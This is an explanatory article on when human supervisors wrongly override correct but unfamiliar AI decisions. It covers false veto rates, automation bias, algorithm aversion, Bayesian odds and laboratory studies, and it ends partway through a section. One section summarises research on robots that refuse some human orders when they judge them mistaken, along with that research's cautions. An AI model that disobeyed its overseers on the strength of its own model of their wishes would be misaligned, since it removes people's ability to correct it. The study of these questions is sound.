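# Human override of unfamiliar but correct AI decisions

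## What an override is and the two ways it goes wrong

Many AI systems work under a human supervisor who has the authority to stop them. An override, also called a veto, occurs when the supervisor blocks the system's decision or replaces it with another. Overrides exist to catch machine errors, but a supervisor can also reject a correct decision. The temptation to do so is strong when the decision looks unlike anything the supervisor was trained to do.

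Loon, a company that provided internet service from balloons in the stratosphere, had such a case. Its balloons drifted on the wind, and navigation software steered them by changing their altitude to reach a current going the right way. Staff who steered by hand tended to keep close to a straight line on the map. When the software sent a balloon on a zig-zag, the engineers were so surprised that they "manually over-rode the system", writes Loon's technology chief, Candido (2019), in *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*. Later they let a balloon finish the manoeuvre, which sailors call tacking, and it set a flight-time record from Puerto Rico to Peru.

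The story comes from a company blog, and the company has little reason to mention the odd-looking plans that staff were right to stop. There is also no way to know how the first balloon would have fared if the engineers had left it alone.

Loon's straight line was a habit. Many professions write such habits down and teach them as standard methods, which are called doctrine. An army's rules for planning an attack are one example. An unfamiliar but correct decision is an AI decision that departs from doctrine, or from the supervisor's own method, and would do at least as well as what the supervisor would have done instead. It need not be the best decision possible.

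The departure can be mundane. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a demonstration ride on which the delivery company's routing software sent the driver past several homes on the way to another stop. The software had calculated that it would cost less to come back later in the day, since the extra stops could rule out a better sequence or put other promised deliveries at risk. Researchers use the term strategic conformance for how closely a machine's way of solving a problem matches its human supervisor's, and it was low for both the balloon's zig-zag and the skipped houses.

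### The four outcomes

An AI decision is correct or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues counted all four in an experiment on used-car prices (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026). They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not do so for a living. Each person looked at 16 listings, saw an AI model's verdict on the asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had already determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly three in four.

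| | Human accepts | Human overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is correct (75% of trials)** | Correct advice accepted: 54.2% | Correct advice rejected: 20.8% |
| **AI is wrong (25% of trials)** | Wrong advice accepted: 15.3% | Wrong advice rejected: 9.7% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that the human overrides. In the table, this is 9.7 out of 25, or about 39%. The false veto rate is the share of correct AI decisions that the human overrides, here 20.8 out of 75, or about 28%.

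The two rates have different denominators, the number of right verdicts and the number of wrong ones. Participants were more likely to reject a wrong verdict than a right one, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But right verdicts were three times as common, so overrides introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. Participants were right on about 64% of trials, and would have been right on 75% if they had accepted every verdict.

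Correcting a wrong verdict by overriding it was also easier in the car task than it is in most work, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who rejected the wrong one chose the right one. A commander who rejects a poor course of action, the military term for a candidate plan, may well choose a worse one.

A second scheme also records the person's answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it for cases where this first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. If the person was right, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and switching to the AI's is over-reliance. If the AI was right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance.

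The second scheme is more informative for unfamiliar decisions, because a supervisor would seldom have reached them alone. The plain false veto rate mixes these decisions with easy ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 correct decisions, 90 of which match what the supervisor would have done anyway, and the supervisor rejects five of the other ten. The false veto rate is 5% overall, but 50% among the ten decisions the supervisor would not have made alone.

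### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong directive, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An omission fits in the table above if the lack of a warning counts as a decision that no action is needed.

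In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured both. Eighty students sat at a simplified flight simulator, kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and responded to 100 events on a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They were told that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, though the correct reading was on the screen.

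These students estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They underrated the aid and still followed it when they should not have, which is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people how much they trust a system. Over the whole session, they did better with the aid than without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

The two kinds of error may need different remedies. In a second experiment, Skitka explained both errors to some participants in advance. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 among those given the ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

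Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, a disposition to reject a machine's advice even when one knows, or could find out, that it is better than the alternative. It can lead to a false veto, but not every false veto results from it. Loon's engineers had never seen their software tack before, and someone who stops an untested manoeuvre may be making a sensible mistake. Likewise, a person who accepts a wrong answer from a very reliable machine, when checking would be slow and expensive, need not be biased.

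Research on automation bias and research on algorithm aversion developed separately. The first began in the cockpits of the 1990s, when computers were taking over tasks such as finding fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of such aircraft and traced the errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for watchful information seeking. Research on algorithm aversion grew out of older studies comparing clinical judgment with statistical formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954 and found that the formulas did as well as clinicians or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies. People still preferred human judges. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named that preference in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran experiments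 on one of its causes, the loss of confidence after people see an algorithm err.

As a result, cockpit researchers have mostly studied bad advice that people accept, while forecasting researchers have mostly studied good advice that people refuse. European law addresses the first problem. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which require that supervisors be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and stay aware of automation bias. The article has no matching clause about rejecting correct outputs.

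### Both errors in the same person

As a group, the car buyers were neither consistently too trusting of the machine nor consistently too distrustful, since they accepted about 61% of its wrong verdicts and rejected 28% of its right ones.

We should expect this of anyone who cannot see directly which decisions are correct. Supervisors have to rely on cues, and a weak cue produces errors in both directions. A supervisor who approves whatever resembles their own plan will approve a machine's mistakes when they look familiar and block its good ideas when they don't. The same supervisor can make both errors without changing their attitude towards machines.

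Becoming more or less suspicious does not help much either, since it tends to raise or lower the false veto rate and the catch rate together. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, in addition to the overall verdict. The false veto rate fell from about 30% to 25%, but the catch rate also fell, from about 42% to 36%. Participants had become readier to agree with the AI but no better at judging when it was right. The change came from listings on which the two separate verdicts matched, although the researchers had made sure that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they matched.

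*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found both errors among teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the times they had initially been right. The second rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. In the study's examples, a strong team relied on the AI too little and a weak one relied on it too much, which suggests that skill affects which error people tend to make.

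A low acceptance rate proves neither algorithm aversion nor good judgment. Two supervisors could each override 30 of a machine's 100 decisions, 75 of which are correct, and so both accept 70%. If the first rejects all 25 wrong decisions and five correct ones, that supervisor has a catch rate of 100% and a false veto rate of about 7%. If the second rejects five wrong decisions and 25 correct ones, the rates are 20% and 33%. Overriding 30 decisions at random would also give an acceptance rate of 70%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the general point in a review of 22 experiments. Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice, but neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or change their answer.

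### The outcome nobody sees

An override is a mistake only if the rejected decision would have done better than whatever replaced it. Usually nobody finds out whether it would have, because the rejected decision never takes effect. Mishra and colleagues could fill in all four cells of their table only because experts had already judged the price of every car.

Suppose that the same totals came from a workplace where people find out whether a decision was right only if it goes ahead. The records would show that supervisors overrode 30.5% of the machine's decisions and that another 15.3% went ahead and proved wrong, but not how many of the overrides were justified. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none were justified, to about 67%, if all were. The false veto rate would correspondingly fall between 36% and zero.

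Counts of known failures are likely to overstate automation bias and understate false vetoes. When a supervisor accepts a bad decision, the result may be a crash or a wrong diagnosis, which someone will probably investigate. Rejecting a good decision usually leads to an ordinary outcome that could have been somewhat better, so it is less likely to be noticed.

Letting the machine proceed helps show whether its decision was right, but doesn't settle the question. In late 2017 Candido noticed four Loon balloons holding position over empty ocean south of Puerto Rico and suspected a configuration error. Balloons leaving the island normally drifted southwest, crossed South America and looped back. Candido checked the wind forecasts before doing anything and found that the winds were about to change and would carry the balloons straight back, which they did. Candido reports that waiting was quicker,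 and it very likely was, but none of the four balloons took the longer route, so the comparison rests on an estimate. One good result can also be partly due to lucky weather.

Researchers have found partial solutions to the problem. They can use laboratory questions with known answers, simulators that also run the rejected plan, and game programs that score the move a player refused. In courts and companies, they can compare decision-makers who handled similar cases. Accident investigators try to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Each method has limits. For example, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who have no professional doctrine for a machine to depart from. Comparing the chosen plan with the rejected one is harder still when an opponent gains from the decision-maker's errors and adapts to cause them. Replaying the rejected plan against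 what the opponent actually did is not enough, because the opponent would have responded to that plan differently.

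## When an override lowers error: the theory

The car buyers would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI verdict. But if the AI had been right only half the time, buyers with the same catch rate and false veto rate would have been more accurate than the AI. Whether overrides lower error depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the supervisor's two rates, and a short formula gives the condition.

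Let *p* be the chance that the AI's decision is right, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false veto rate. A vetoed decision needs a replacement, which may fail. Let *r* be the chance that the replacement works if the vetoed decision was wrong, and *s* the chance that it works if the vetoed decision was right.

Without overrides, the error rate is 1 − p. An override removes an error when the AI is wrong, the supervisor vetoes its decision and the replacement works. This happens in a share (1 − p) × d × r of all decisions. An override adds an error when the AI is right, the supervisor vetoes its decision anyway and the replacement fails, which happens in a share p × f × (1 − s). Overrides therefore lower error only if

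(1 − p) × d × r > p × f × (1 − s)

For example, a supervisor who catches 60% of wrong decisions and whose replacements work half the time has d = 0.6 and r = s = 0.5.

| AI is right (p) | False veto rate (f) | Error without overrides | Errors removed | Errors added | Error with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 3% | 9% | 16% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 3% | 2.25% | 9.25% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 12% | 6% | 34% |

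The supervisor with a 20% false veto rate makes the 90% machine worse and the 60% machine better, with the same skill at telling good decisions from bad. Rearranging the condition shows how much skill a given machine calls for:

d / f > p / (1 − p) × (1 − s) / r

In the table, the last fraction equals 1. If the machine is right 90% of the time, overrides lower error only if the supervisor is more than nine times as likely to veto a wrong decision as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the supervisor must be more than 99 times as likely. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors must therefore veto less than 40% of correct decisions with the 60% machine, 6.7% with the 90% machine and 0.6% with the 99% machine. A more accurate machine needs a more discriminating supervisor. It also leaves less to gain, since this supervisor could remove at most 0.3 percentage points of error from the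 99% machine.

A supervisor with a good fallback can judge the AI's decisions less accurately and still lower error. If replacements worked 90% of the time, whatever the AI had proposed, the supervisor in the first row would cut error from 10% to 6.4%. A factory robot can often stop, so a false veto only delays work by a few minutes. But r and s may well be low where supervisors are most tempted to override. A machine tends to fail on hard cases, where the human's replacement may fail too. And if the machine has departed from doctrine because doctrine would not work in this situation, a supervisor who returns to doctrine will replace a sound plan with one that fails.

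The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If an uncaught machine error does more than twice as much harm as a wrong human replacement, even the supervisor in the first row is worth having, although errors rise from 10% to 16% of decisions. This is a serious argument for a human veto over rare and catastrophic actions, but it doesn't support a veto over routine ones.

### When "this looks wrong to me" should count

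The condition describes a habit of overriding over many decisions, but a supervisor has to judge each decision individually by how it looks. Suppose the supervisor in the first row vetoes whatever looks wrong. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, and 60 of those look wrong. The other 900 are right, but 180 of those look wrong too. So 240 decisions look wrong, and only 60 of them, or 25%, are wrong.

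Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds that the decision is wrong, after seeing it = odds before seeing it × (chance that a wrong decision looks wrong / chance that a right one does)

Before the supervisor looks at the decision, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9. The fraction is 60% over 20%, or 3, and multiplying by it gives new odds of 1 to 3. The supervisor's unease is evidence, since it raises the chance of error from 10% to 25%, but it doesn't justify a veto. When replacements work half the time, a veto lowers error only if the decision is more likely wrong than right. In general, the odds that it is wrong must exceed (1 − s) / r. A 25% chance of error is a good reason to make a quick check, as Candido did by consulting the wind forecasts before touching the four balloons.

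If only 5% of right decisions looked wrong, 105 decisions in 1,000 would look wrong, and 60 of those (57%) would be wrong. Vetoing decisions that look wrong would then reduce error slightly.

Whether an override lowers error therefore depends on how often *correct* decisions look wrong to the particular supervisor, which happens more when strategic conformance is low. If a machine's right decisions look strange as often as its wrong ones, strangeness is no evidence of error. It can even suggest that a decision is right. Suppose software uses the textbook method unless it finds a clear improvement. If it is right 90% of the time, and 10% of its wrong decisions and 20% of its right ones look strange, a strange decision has only about a 5% chance of being wrong.

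A supervisor needs a record of how strange-looking decisions turned out to find this fraction, because studying the plan more closely won't reveal it. Loon's engineers had no such record when they first saw a balloon tack. Without one, it helps to ask what exactly looks wrong. An objection like "That route crosses a bridge that closed this morning" will seldom be true of a good decision, whereas "I have never seen a balloon do that" will be true of many good decisions by a machine with its own methods.

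The starting odds also matter. A machine that is right 90% of the time on average may be right only 60% of the time in conditions unlike its training. In those conditions, the same unease, with the same fraction of 3, gives odds of 2 to 1 that the decision is wrong, and the supervisor should veto it. An unfamiliar situation is therefore a better reason for suspicion than an unfamiliar plan in a situation the machine has handled many times, particularly if an opponent chose the situation to make the machine fail.

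Disagreement is not in itself a sign of trouble. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a machine 90%, on questions with two answers, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 34 on average, and the machine will be right on 27 of those. Someone who always overrode the machine when they disagreed would be right 70% of the time, the same as without it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, make the related point that advice can improve an expert's judgment only by contradicting it. They add that contradictions take up the expert's time, so advice the expert will probably reject may not be worth giving.

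### Broken legs

The closed bridge is a modern version of an example Paul Meehl used in 1954, which became the classic argument for letting people make exceptions to a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996) retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and should therefore abandon the 84% estimate.

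The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included one. But there are many such rare facts, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. So the argument for exceptions isn't trivial, and Meehl, who spent decades defending formulas against clinicians, took it seriously.

The reply is that any difference in accuracy between a clinician and a formula must come from the cases where they disagree, since they are equally accurate when they make the same prediction. If clinicians' departures from the formula were right more often than not, clinicians would be more accurate overall. In the review of 136 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. In most of these studies, the clinicians also had information that the formula lacked, so they had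 the chance to spot a broken leg.

Grove and Meehl concluded that clinicians' exceptions "tend to be incorrect". That is a little too strong for the studies in which clinicians and formulas were equally accurate, since each must have been right in about half of the disputed cases. Grove and Meehl also conceded that clinicians disagree with a formula for other reasons, such as weighting the same facts poorly or inconsistently. Clinicians' deliberate exceptions might therefore improve accuracy even if their disagreements as a whole do not, in which case forbidding exceptions would make clinicians less accurate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate exceptions from other disagreements, and advised clinicians to make exceptions but set a high threshold for them.

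The broken-leg example sets a high bar for overriding a prediction. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person with a broken leg will probably stay home that evening. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner has weaker grounds for an override, because it may be wrong about the change of heart and nobody has established how far such a change reduces reoffending.

Special facts also turn up on both sides of a decision. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a trick that Dawes played on a graduate admissions committee in Oregon. Dawes told colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed a cut-off based on grades and test scores, but also included those below it who had a particular strength. The colleagues didn't notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission.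 For each one, there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. However, the trick tested the formula only against the committee's opinion, not against how the students would have done.

Dawes and colleagues also report a more direct test, in which people picked the winners of a baseball award from past seasons. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Both baseball experts and non-experts did worse than the rule alone would have, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less. This is a small example of the broken-leg problem, since the experts knew more facts that seemed to justify an exception. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this arrangement, in which people see a model's output and try to improve on it, in only a few settings.

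The extra knowledge sometimes improves predictions. In one medical study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system did. A later version of the system outperformed such judgments, and Dawes and colleagues recommend adding whatever experts notice to the model to measure how much it helps. That is good advice for whoever builds the next version, but it doesn't help a supervisor who learned about the bridge this morning.

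The broken-leg argument justifies an override when the supervisor knows a fact that the machine lacks. It doesn't justify rejecting a plan for looking strange, because strangeness adds no new fact about the world. Even a supervisor who knows a relevant fact needs to know whether the machine has already taken it into account.

### Evidence that human and machine share

Suppose an army manual warns against attacking uphill, and on the manual's evidence alone the odds are 3 to 1 that a proposed attack is a bad idea. A planning system whose training data included the manual has already taken this warning into account. It also has sensor data that favour the attack by 5 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the attack by 5 to 3, so the system recommends it. The commander, who has read only the manual, starts at 3 to 1 against. If the commander treats the system's 5 to 3 as independent evidence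 and multiplies the two odds, the result is 9 to 5 against. The commander then vetoes a good plan because the calculation counts the manual's warning twice.

This mistake is called correlation neglect. It can just as easily lead a commander to accept a bad plan, if the shared evidence favours the plan and only they have seen evidence against it.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person and an AI that each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each side's clues add up to a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if they favour yes, negative if they favour no, and further from zero the stronger the evidence. The person answers yes if a weighted sum of the two ratios is positive and no if it is negative.

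Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would adjust the weights for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, and would never do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone. Someone with complete correlation neglect ignores the overlap. They multiply the AI's number by a trust factor, β, and add the result to their own. A β of 1 means they take the AI's evidence at face value, and a lower β means they discount it.

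Under complete neglect, the person does worse with the AI than without it if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak enough. At full trust, the first condition holds when the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. Within part of this range, a more capable AI lowers the person's accuracy further, because it supplies more evidence that the person counts twice. The loss is small. For a person who is right 76% of the time alone, with full trust and an overlap of 90%, the model's formula gives an accuracy of about 75% at the worst point. The loss also occurs only when the AI is weaker than the person.

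If the person's evidence overlaps at all with the AI's and the person neglects the overlap, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than the team does, and the person's contribution adds noise. Distrust limits the harm from double counting a weak AI's evidence, but it also lowers the capability at which the AI alone beats the team. The best level of trust therefore depends on how capable the AI is, as the best veto policy did in the override condition.

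Kong and colleagues then estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it.

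| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.071 | 0.127 |

Giving workers the final say lowered performance by about three percentage points with GPT-4o, but with Llama the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated trust factor was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much of the overlap workers accounted for.

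With that trust factor, even if people ignored the overlap completely, AI help would become harmful only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86, and it was far lower. Double counting was therefore a minor issue in ChatBench, and the main loss came from people discounting good advice. Professions with a shared doctrine could be different. The estimated overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, where people and AI presumably use similar methods, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest next measuring radiologists who read X-rays with and without AI.

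The figure of 0.285 may not measure distrust alone. The researchers calculated the strength of the AI's evidence on each question from its accuracy over up to 50 attempts, but workers saw only one response and couldn't know that accuracy. Someone who can't tell the AI's reliable answers from its guesses will give both a middling weight, even with no prejudice against machines.

A simulation partly supports this reading. Where a worker and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was likelier to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. This rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers could read the AI's explanation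 and sometimes see that it was bad, while the rule did not take explanations into account. Being able to override was useful when the AI was weak, and the workers had some skill at it.

### Why experience may not correct the supervisor

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a supervisor who has no dislike of machines but still fails to learn how far to trust one by watching it work. In the paper's example, a doctor decides with a machine's help whether patients need a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than their own and revises that belief as results come in, but only patients who have a biopsy produce results.

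In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A better machine would flag 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy patients, and a worse one 70% and 30%. The doctor has the better machine, currently trusts it, and biopsies everyone it flags, finding 90 cancers and 90 false alarms. Each cancer found multiplies the odds that the machine is better by only about 1.3, because a worse machine would also catch most cancers. Each false alarm divides those odds by three, because a worse machine is three times as likely to flag a healthy patient. After equal numbers of each, the doctor's trust collapses even though the machine is the better one.

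The machine's main advantage was that it spared 810 healthy patients a biopsy, 180 more than the worse machine would have. Without biopsy results, the doctor learns nothing from these patients.

Once trust is gone, the doctor goes back to doing biopsies on their own judgment, including some against the machine's recommendation. These biopsies test the machine's negative calls as well as its positive ones. The machine does well on this fuller evidence, and trust returns. Then the false alarms pile up again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better than the doctor but cases that need action are rare enough, this cycle never ends. The doctor keeps overriding the machine but never gives up on it for good. With the numbers above, "rare enough" means fewer than about one case in three.

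If the machine is worse than the doctor and cases that need action are common, the doctor may come to trust it permanently, because most of its flags prove correct and the doctor does not see the cancers it misses. Luck in the early cases can determine whether the doctor settles on trust or distrust.

In this model, only some overrides reveal whether the machine was right. A doctor who overrules its "no" and does a biopsy finds out, but one who overrules its "yes" and sends the patient home does not. When the machine proposes bold action and the supervisor's veto means doing nothing, the supervisor doesn't learn whether the veto was a mistake.

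The doctor in the model ignores every patient who had no biopsy. The better machine flags 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse one would flag 340, so a real doctor who knew those rates could tell the machines apart by counting flags. Real supervisors rarely know the rates, however, and following up a sample of the patients who were sent home would be more dependable. Gurkan, in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, similarly recommends learning from the machine "constantly, not just selectively".

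### When the machine can refuse the override

If supervisors can keep vetoing correct decisions indefinitely, one might let the machine refuse some of those vetoes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyze the benefits and risks of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their examples, a self-driving car should clearly give way when its owner takes the wheel because it is going too fast in the snow, but clearly not when a child switches it to manual driving by accident.

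In one model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot chooses whether to comply. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The human is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the human cares about, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, and takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

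The robot's advantage comes from being able to use the person's past orders as well as the latest one. If someone has asked for decaf every evening for a month and then presses the button next to it, the month of orders is better evidence of what they want than the last press. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the human, making the best use of the orders, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human never errs. As the robot's estimate of what the human wants improves, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best available. The gain is eventually larger with a more error-prone human, but it takes longer to appear because that human's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

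A machine that always yields to an imperfect human can never outperform that human's orders. The proof, however, assumes that the robot's model is right, and human control exists largely in case it isn't. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out features that the human cared about, the robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, but it still ended up with the full advantage over a blindly obedient one.

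A robot with a missing feature is like the formula in Meehl's broken-leg example, because it doesn't account for something the human knows. When the human orders a detour for a reason that the robot has no variable for, the robot treats a sensible order as a mistake. The override is most valuable when the robot's own calculations give it the least reason to comply.

Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. Almost any single order would be the best choice under some set of preferences, so a robot that picks the preferences under which the order was most likely should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. Their robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without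 the safeguard when features were missing and no worse when none were. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people are more reliable.

The simulated human makes random mistakes, which average out over many orders. But a supervisor trained in a doctrine may reject the same kind of good plan every time. A robot that learned from those vetoes would mistake them for a preference and stop proposing such plans.

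## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

People's mistakes about machine advice usually follow patterns. In laboratory experiments, how often people accept the advice depends on how much work it takes to check, whether they have seen the machine fail, whose judgment the advice would replace, and how expert they think they are. Researchers can separate these influences because they know the right answers and can change one condition at a time.

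### The effort of checking

Students in Skitka's experiment followed about four of six wrong directives from the machine, although gauges on the same screen showed the correct reading. They may have seen the gauges and believed the machine instead, or they may never have looked at them.

To find out which, Skitka ran a test in which participants didn't have to look for information. Seventy students read a scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine aircraft. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, while the researchers varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport. In one case, the computer was said to be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. On average, the students had no preference for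 the computer. They usually chose the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students showed no overall bias in a similar scenario about a car.

So the students at the simulator probably followed wrong directives because they hadn't checked the gauges, not because they thought the machine was more reliable. The comparison is imperfect, since the students were also busy with a joystick.

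In the experiment where Skitka explained the two kinds of error to some participants, others were told that they *must* verify every directive, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced the number of wrong directives they followed. Adding a second student as co-pilot didn't either, although the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve and so watched only part of the time.

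A sense of responsibility seems to matter more, but it is hard to create. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Among airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance didn't significantly change, so feeling accountable may be a sign of a careful pilot rather than what makes a pilot careful. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared, so what a supervisor later tells an investigator about their checks may be sincere but false.

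Rejecting advice can take effort too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. To reject a figure, some workers only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

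Workers who had to supply the right figure before an override let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for workers' characteristics and the time they took. The separate verdicts similarly lowered both the catch rate and the false veto rate for the car buyers.

Some of the workers had answered a questionnaire about AI a week earlier. Among them, those with a less favourable view of AI rejected more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. This doesn't show that sceptics make better supervisors in general, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so even someone who rejected figures at random would have lowered the error rate. The same suspicion could easily raise error with a machine that is right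 90% of the time.

### Seeing the machine fail

The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name tested how people respond to seeing a forecaster make mistakes. In the first, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to play a business-school admissions officer and forecast real students' performance as a percentile among their classmates. Participants and a statistical model made forecasts from the same eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality.

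The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out, one saw the model's results for 15 students, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own forecasts fail did not put them off their own judgment in the same way. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

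It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model. Its forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average, which is only slightly better than knowing nothing about the students. If their results were evenly spread, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by about 25. But people's own forecasts missed by about 27 points, and their mistake was to lose confidence in the model because of its errors without also losing confidence in themselves because of their own.

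The effect also appeared with a much better model, in a task that involved ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. People's forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error, yet seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. Among only those who saw the model outperform the human forecasts, the drop could have been due to chance in the first experiment, which had 410 participants in total, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036.

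Beck and colleagues found no such effect. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the next seven. Two features of the task may explain why. Workers had to spot the early errors themselves, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast. Workers could also check each new figure against the table, so they had less need to judge the machine overall. Dietvorst's participants had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model for all ten students. A machine's past errors probably matter most when its supervisor can't check the current decision.

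### Whose judgment the machine replaces

A person who rejects a machine's advice may distrust the machine, or may prefer their own opinion to anyone else's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) separated these two explanations by comparing how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from other people.

In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it to some participants as the estimate of other people and to the rest as the output of an algorithm. They then measured how far each person moved towards it:

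weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

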